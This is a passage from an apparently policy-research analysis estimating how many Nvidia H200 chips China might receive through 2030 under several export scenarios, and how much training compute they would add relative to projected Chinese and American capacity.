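If sales never resume, Nvidia sells the H200s it set aside for China to customers elsewhere and then stops making the chip. This can happen without a new law or another decision by Beijing.

The small-batch scenario assumes that China receives 60,000 chips in each quarter the market is open, as in 2026. Sales restart in late 2027, when Congress has moved on, and continue for two quarters of 2028. The new president's review limits sales to one quarter in 2029. The market is also open for one quarter in 2030, but buyers take only half as many chips because Chinese chips have improved. Nvidia could supply these chips from existing stock if it set aside 270,000 H200s. Total deliveries would pass Beijing's reported ceiling of 200,000 during 2028, so China would have to grant a second allowance.

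In the third scenario, Chinese companies receive all the 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026, and BIS then approves the same number again. For simplicity, the calculation treats AMD's share of the approvals as H200s. It also assumes that Nvidia resumes early in 2027 and that Beijing stops limiting imports, which leaves three limits:

| Year | Licences available | Nvidia's supply | Demand | Delivered |
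|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 820,000 | 600,000 | 2 million | 600,000 |
| 2028 | 1.1 million | 500,000 | 1 million | 500,000 |
| 2029 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 2030 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |

Supply is the tightest limit at first. Nvidia can sell the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong in 2027 but makes few new ones until the shortage eases in 2028. The supply figures for 2028 and 2029 are guesses at what Nvidia might produce if it kept a Hopper line open for China, and the 2030 supply is chips left over from 2029. Demand falls by half in 2028 and by more than half in 2029, as the Ascend 960 and then the 970 reach customers.

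This scenario also requires BIS to raise its cap of roughly a million H200s, because deliveries would reach it in 2028. If BIS licensed a Blackwell chip after the proposed ban expired, Chinese companies would switch to it. Fewer H200s would then reach China, but China's computing power would grow faster.

Weighting the three totals by the 35, 50 and 15 percent chances of the closed, intermittent and open policy paths gives an average of about 450,000 H200s. More than half of that average comes from the open path. The average is probably too high, since even an open market might not deliver as many H200s as that path assumes. The intermittent path's small-batch total of 330,000 is a better single guess.

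### Mainland, Hong Kong and abroad

Nearly all of the 60,000 H200s delivered in 2026 seem to have gone to the mainland. The 600,000 in Hong Kong count as deliveries only once a Chinese company buys them, whether or not they leave the city.

| Location at the end of 2030 | Sales never resume | Small batches | Full delivery and renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland | 60,000 | 300,000 | 1,660,000 |
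| Hong Kong | 0 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Abroad | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Hong Kong figures are rough guesses based on the city's shortage of electricity. If Beijing let companies buy all 880,000 approved chips but admitted only 200,000 to the mainland, the other 680,000 would need about 480 megawatts, and many would probably sit in warehouses. Large deliveries therefore depend on Beijing opening the mainland.

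The figure for chips abroad is zero because BIS still presumes denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China.

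## How much training compute loosening would add by 2030

If H200 sales restart in small batches, they would add about 200,000 H100-equivalents to China's computing power at the end of 2030, less than 1 percent of the projected total. If Washington and Beijing both allow unrestricted deliveries, the chips would add about 1 million, or 4 to 5 percent. The effect would be greatest around 2028, before Chinese chip production is likely to take off. Unrestricted deliveries could raise China's computing power by about 12 percent at that point.

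### From chips to training runs

The amount of training a group of chips can do depends on four numbers:

Training FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

An H200 has a peak rate of 989 teraFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. At 35 percent utilisation, one chip therefore performs:

989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP

Multiplying by the number of chips gives the size of the run:

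| H200s | What the number represents | Training FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Reported deliveries to ByteDance or Tencent | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 20,000 | Both companies' deliveries together | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 150,000 | BIS approvals for Tencent | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 880,000 | All BIS approvals by May 2026 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3.4 million | All chips requested by May 2026 | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |

The last two rows treat all the chips as H200s in a single cluster, which is unrealistic because many companies shared the approvals and some of the chips were AMD's. Nvidia had sold only about 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026).

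The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some newer models probably took more, but developers rarely publish the figure. Tencent could nearly match the Grok 4 run in 100 days with all 150,000 of its approved chips, but it would need more than four years with the 10,000 it is known to have received.

The table may understate what the chips could do. Epoch AI expects frontier training runs to last about nine months by around 2027, and thinks longer runs would not make economic sense. Over nine months, the same chips would do 2.7 times as much computation as the table shows. The H200 is also twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which developers were only starting to use for training in 2025, according to IFP. Together, the two changes would raise every figure in the table about fivefold, if utilisation held up.

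### Stock, cluster and run

Published estimates of "Chinese compute" can refer to all the AI chips in the country, the largest cluster one company can assemble, or the largest training run.

China had about 2 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up 660,000 of these, or roughly a third, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's worldwide sales figures also imply a total of about 2 million. It counts about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total from how much AI Chinese companies run, and puts it between 558,000 and 2.8 million.

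China's largest cluster is much smaller than its total stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and will have 141,000 in early 2028. The largest known American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If China could put its entire stock in one place, the cluster would be only a little larger than Colossus 2.

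The size of the largest training run depends on how much of a cluster its owner will commit for months, since developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. The Carnegie Endowment points out that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research rather than for training or running its public models. In 100 days at 35 percent utilisation, the Horinger site could in theory do about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the total used to train Grok 4, though its Ascend chips would probably do less in practice.

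Chinese companies have already tried large training runs without imported chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If these performed like Huawei's Ascend 910C, at 60 percent of an H100, they would match about 30,000 H200s, three times as many as any one buyer is known to have received.

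An imported chip always adds to China's stock of AI chips at first, but it adds to the country's largest training run only if it goes to the company doing that run or frees another chip there. A few hundred thousand H200s spread over ten companies could therefore improve Chinese AI services and research without making the largest run much larger.

### What published estimates count

None of the main estimates follows exports to 2030. Most cover a single year, and they assume very different numbers of chips.

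| Estimate | Exports to China | Unit | Main result | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, October 2025 | 1.1 to 3.1 million B300-equivalents | TPP | American lead in new computing power falls from 31 times to 4 times or less | 2026 |
| IFP, December 2025 | H200s without a limit | 8-bit or 4-bit speed | American lead falls from 21–49 times to between 6.7 and about 1.2 times | 2026 |
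| McGuire, December 2025 | 3 million H200s, then 4.5 million | TPP | First year's imports exceed what China could make in any year before 2028 or 2029 | 2026–2027 |
| CNAS, January 2026 | 890,000 H200-equivalents | 8-bit speed and TPP | About twice China's own output | 2026 |
| IFP, March 2026 | Up to 1 million chips | Computing power | About four times China's own output | 2026 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | None | H100-equivalents | Huawei makes about 1 million in 2028 and, in an optimistic case, 12 to 18 million in 2030 | 2026–2028, with a rough figure for 2030 |

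The Institute for Progress (IFP) analysed exports of the B30A, the half-size Blackwell chip that Trump declined to approve. It assumed that American companies would make chips equal to 6.89 million B300s in 2026, that Chinese companies would make the equivalent of 167,000, and that American buyers would get three-quarters of whatever China didn't buy. Its three export scenarios differ in China's share:

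| B30A scenario for 2026 | China's purchases in H100-equivalents | American lead if production expands | American lead if production is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 4.3 million | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| China buys 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 7.4 million | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| China buys 45 percent of all American companies' planned output | 12 million | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

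The 26 percent is based on the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. The last row is an extreme case because Google and Amazon, which usually rent out their chips, would have to start selling them to China. When production is fixed, each chip China buys is one fewer for other customers, so the American lead shrinks both because China has more chips and because the US has fewer.

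That table converts chips to H100-equivalents by TPP, which counts a B300 as 3.8 H100s. A B300 would count as only 2.3 H100s at 8 bits, and as nearly seven if developers learned to train fully in 4 bits. The choice of precision explains much of the range in IFP's later H200 estimate. IFP found no evidence that companies were yet using Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed to train large models, so the 8-bit comparison was the better one for training in December 2025.

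IFP estimates that, measured by 8-bit performance, a training cluster of H200s costs about 50 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. A B300 server reaches 36 petaFLOPS and an H200 server 16, so the H200 buyer needs 2.25 times as many servers. For every $100 spent on the B300 cluster, $71 goes to servers, $19 to networking and $10 to energy. The H200 cluster costs $145, of which about $87 goes to servers, $43 to networking and $15 to energy. Measured by 4-bit performance, the H200 cluster would cost roughly five times as much as the B300 cluster. IFP assumed that the H200's higher cost would reduce what China bought, but that the Chinese government would offer up to $15 billion in subsidies.

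McGuire, who assumed the largest H200 exports, compared the clusters Chinese companies could build with xAI's Colossus, then the largest data centre. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split 3 million chips equally, each would get 750,000, almost three times the capacity of Colossus. By the formula above, each company could do a training run of 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. But the newer Colossus 2 is twice as powerful as a cluster of 750,000 H200s.

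CNAS based its estimate on the cap in the January 2026 rule. It assumed that American customers had bought 85 percent of the 2 million H200s Nvidia had sold, which would let China buy 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X brought the total to 890,000 H200-equivalents. The total would rise to 2.3 million if BIS allowed every chip that meets the rule's performance limits, including the H100. CNAS concluded that 890,000 would be enough to train models as good as the best American ones at the time. That looks right if one developer had most of the chips, since in 100 days all of them together could supply five times the compute used to train Grok 4.

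The estimates also differ on how many chips China makes itself. IFP's March estimate implied only about 250,000 H200-equivalents in 2026, but Epoch AI later estimated 880,000 for Huawei alone. On Epoch's figure, H200 imports up to the cap would have roughly equaled Huawei's output, whereas IFP expected imports to be four times domestic output. The earlier estimates overstated the relative importance of H200 exports, although China would still have gained the same number of chips from them.

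The biggest difference between these estimates and what has happened is the number of chips delivered. By late October 2026, Chinese buyers had received only about 60,000 H200s, 2 percent of McGuire's figure for the year.

### China's computing power in 2030 without the H200

To judge what the H200 would add, one needs a projection of what China would have anyway. The one below starts from a stock of 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and makes four assumptions:

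- Huawei produces 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, 900,000 in 2027, 1 million in 2028, 3 million in 2029 and 8 million in 2030.
- Other Chinese chipmakers together produce half as much as Huawei, the ratio IFP took from the research firm Bernstein.
- Smugglers bring in 400,000 a year, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 for 2025.
- Companies retire 5 percent of their chips each year, or lose them to failures.

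Huawei's projected jump in 2030 depends on memory. Epoch AI's optimistic figure of 12 to 18 million for that year assumes that China expands its production of high-bandwidth memory 18-fold from the end of 2026. Epoch AI considers a tenfold expansion reasonable for CXMT, the largest Chinese producer. If Huawei's output scaled in proportion to that tenfold expansion, it would be about 8 million.

Under the projection, China would have about 23 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030. The total would be about 12 million if Huawei made only 1.5 million in 2029 and 2 million in 2030, and about 35 million if it made 4 million and then 15 million. More than half of the 23 million would come from chips made in 2030, so a one-year delay in the memory expansion would cut the total drastically. The projection leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and the weaker graphics cards that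 Nvidia can sell without a licence.

### From gross to net

The net addition by 2030 would be smaller than the number of H200s China imports, because some would replace computing power it would have had anyway and some would no longer be working.

The calculation subtracts 5 percent of H200s a year for wear, as it does for other chips. Owners usually move older chips to less demanding work before scrapping them. IFP found that developers have used each generation of chips for frontier training for about four years, so by 2030 most of China's H200s would probably be running trained models.

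H200s that displace Chinese chips add less compute, but this deduction is small at first, while the chip shortage lasts. The calculation assumes no displacement through 2027. It then assumes that 10 percent of the H200s delivered in 2028 displace Chinese chips, rising to 25 percent in 2029 and 50 percent in 2030 as domestic output grows.

Legal imports may also reduce smuggling. According to Epoch AI, demand on the grey market appeared to fall when Washington lifted its H20 ban in 2025. But about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells, which buyers can't get legally, and an H200 won't satisfy a buyer who wants those. IFP likewise assumed that Blackwell smuggling would continue if H200 sales were legal. The calculation assumes that one H200 in ten replaces an equally powerful smuggled chip.

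Rented chips are the hardest deduction to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 were available to rent, but that is an upper limit on Chinese use, since customers everywhere compete for them. The remote-use rule of November 2026 also makes renting harder, and an H200 that makes up for rented capacity a company has already lost is a real addition. The calculation therefore assumes that only one in ten H200s replaces a chip the company could otherwise have rented. This deduction applies to the compute Chinese developers can use, but wouldn't apply to a count of chips inside China.

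These assumptions give the following results for the three volume scenarios:

| H100-equivalents at the end of 2030 | Sales never resume | Small batches | Full delivery and renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s delivered since 2026 | 60,000 | 330,000 | 1,760,000 |
| Retired or failed | −11,000 | −34,000 | −166,000 |
| Displaced Chinese chips | 0 | −40,000 | −240,000 |
| Replaced smuggled chips | −5,000 | −30,000 | −160,000 |
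| Replaced rented chips | −5,000 | −30,000 | −160,000 |
| Net addition | 39,000 | 196,000 | 1,034,000 |
| Increase if China would otherwise have 12 million | 0.3 percent | 1.6 percent | 8.7 percent |
| Increase if China would otherwise have 23 million | 0.2 percent | 0.8 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Increase if China would otherwise have 35 million | 0.1 percent | 0.6 percent | 2.9 percent |

The percentages compare peak rates, so they probably understate the H200's usefulness. If later Ascends fall as far short of their peak rates as the 910C does, the H200s' contribution to useful computing power would be up to a third larger than the table shows.

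### The addition would matter most around 2028

The figures for 2030 don't show how much the H200s could matter earlier. In the full-delivery scenario, most of the chips arrive in 2027 and 2028, when Huawei's output is growing slowly. The last column below shows how long China would need to reach the same total without H200s, assuming growth in 2031 is the same as in 2030.

| End of year | China's computing power without H200s | Net addition, full delivery | Increase | Time gained |
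|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5.2 million | 530,000 | 10 percent | 4 months |
| 2028 | 6.8 million | 850,000 | 12 percent | 3 months |
| 2029 | 11.4 million | 1.03 million | 9 percent | 6 weeks |
| 2030 | 23.2 million | 1.03 million | 4.5 percent | 3 weeks |

With small batches of H200s, the increase in training compute would peak at about 2.5 percent in 2028, an advantage of less than three weeks. If Chinese memory production grows more slowly than projected, the H200s would give China a longer advantage in every scenario.

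The 2027 and 2028 rows therefore matter more than the 2030 row for opponents of the sales who expect AI to advance very fast in the next two years. A gain of three or four months could matter to them, but it would require Nvidia to resume early in 2027 and Beijing to drop its import limits. Neither looked likely in early December 2026.

### The largest training runs of 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, projected that the largest models of 2030 would take 1,000 times as much computing power to train as the largest at the time. Starting from Grok 4, that would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. An older Epoch AI estimate, which Longterm Wiki's *AI Timelines* repeats, was that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*. At that rate, it would reach about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP by mid-2030.

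Construction plans roughly support 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP as a reasonable figure for the largest American training run, provided that companies can still find the money and electricity. Meta's Hyperion data centre should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and *Largest AI Data Center* finds that the largest site's capacity doubles every seven months. Five more doublings would bring the largest site to about 118 million by December 2030, enough for 3.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Extending the trend that far is risky, because the underlying data probably cover the largest sites only until 2028.

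Suppose one Chinese developer devotes 10 percent of the country's 23 million H100-equivalents to a single training run. That share is fairly generous, since Horinger has only about 4 percent of the 2025 stock, but ChinaTalk assumed a training cluster of 128,000, or between 5 and 23 percent of its estimates of the total. In 100 days, 2.3 million H100-equivalents could do about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The American run would be about 70 times as large, which at fivefold growth a year puts the largest Chinese run about 32 months behind.

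If the net addition from full delivery were spread evenly across Chinese companies, it would make the largest training run 4.5 percent larger and narrow this gap by about 10 days. Small batches would narrow it by two days.

The gain would be larger if one developer got all the H200s. If all were delivered, about 1.6 million would still be working at the end of 2030. Adding them to the largest training run would increase its compute by nearly 70 percent and narrow the gap by about four months. But every other buyer would have to give up its chips, and the developer would have to efficiently run a huge cluster of mixed Nvidia and Chinese chips. Even this upper limit would leave China more than two years behind.

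H200s alone wouldn't be enough to train a frontier model in 2030. Even in one cluster, all 1.76 million could do only about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That is 1 percent of the American forecast and not much more than Colossus 2 could do in 2026. CNAS noted that the American lead would widen if chip exports stayed fixed while American computing power kept growing about threefold a year.

A Chinese company could use several hundred thousand H200s to run experiments, do reinforcement learning and serve customers, and it could train a good model without matching the largest American training run. Comparing only the largest runs leaves out these uses, so the increase in total computing power is a better measure of how much the sales would help Chinese AI as a whole.

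### Which assumption matters most

The number of chips delivered matters far more than any of the deductions. Starting from the small-batch scenario, in which H200s raise China's computing power by 0.8 percent in 2030, the table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Range tested | Increase in China's computing power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| H200s delivered | 60,000 to 1.76 million | 0.2 to 4.5 percent |
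| China's computing power without H200s | 35 million to 12 million | 0.6 to 1.6 percent |
| Chinese, smuggled and rented chips replaced | Twice as many to none | 0.4 to 1.3 percent |
| H200s retired each year | 10 percent to none | 0.7 to 1.0 percent |

The result varies more than twentyfold with the number of chips delivered, and about threefold with each of the next two assumptions. China's total computing power in 2030 therefore depends more on whether Beijing admits the chips and Nvidia ships them than on the disputed question of whether Nvidia's sales displace Huawei's.

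Selling Blackwell chips could add even more compute. In the Institute for Progress's most cautious export scenario, one year of B30A sales would give China 4.3 million H100-equivalents measured by TPP, or about 2.6 million measured at 8 bits. Even the lower figure is two and a half times the net addition from all the H200s in the full-delivery scenario. If Congress let its proposed Blackwell ban expire in 2028 and BIS then licensed sales on that scale, the chips could arrive in 2029, when they would raise China's projected computing power by more than a fifth before any deductions.
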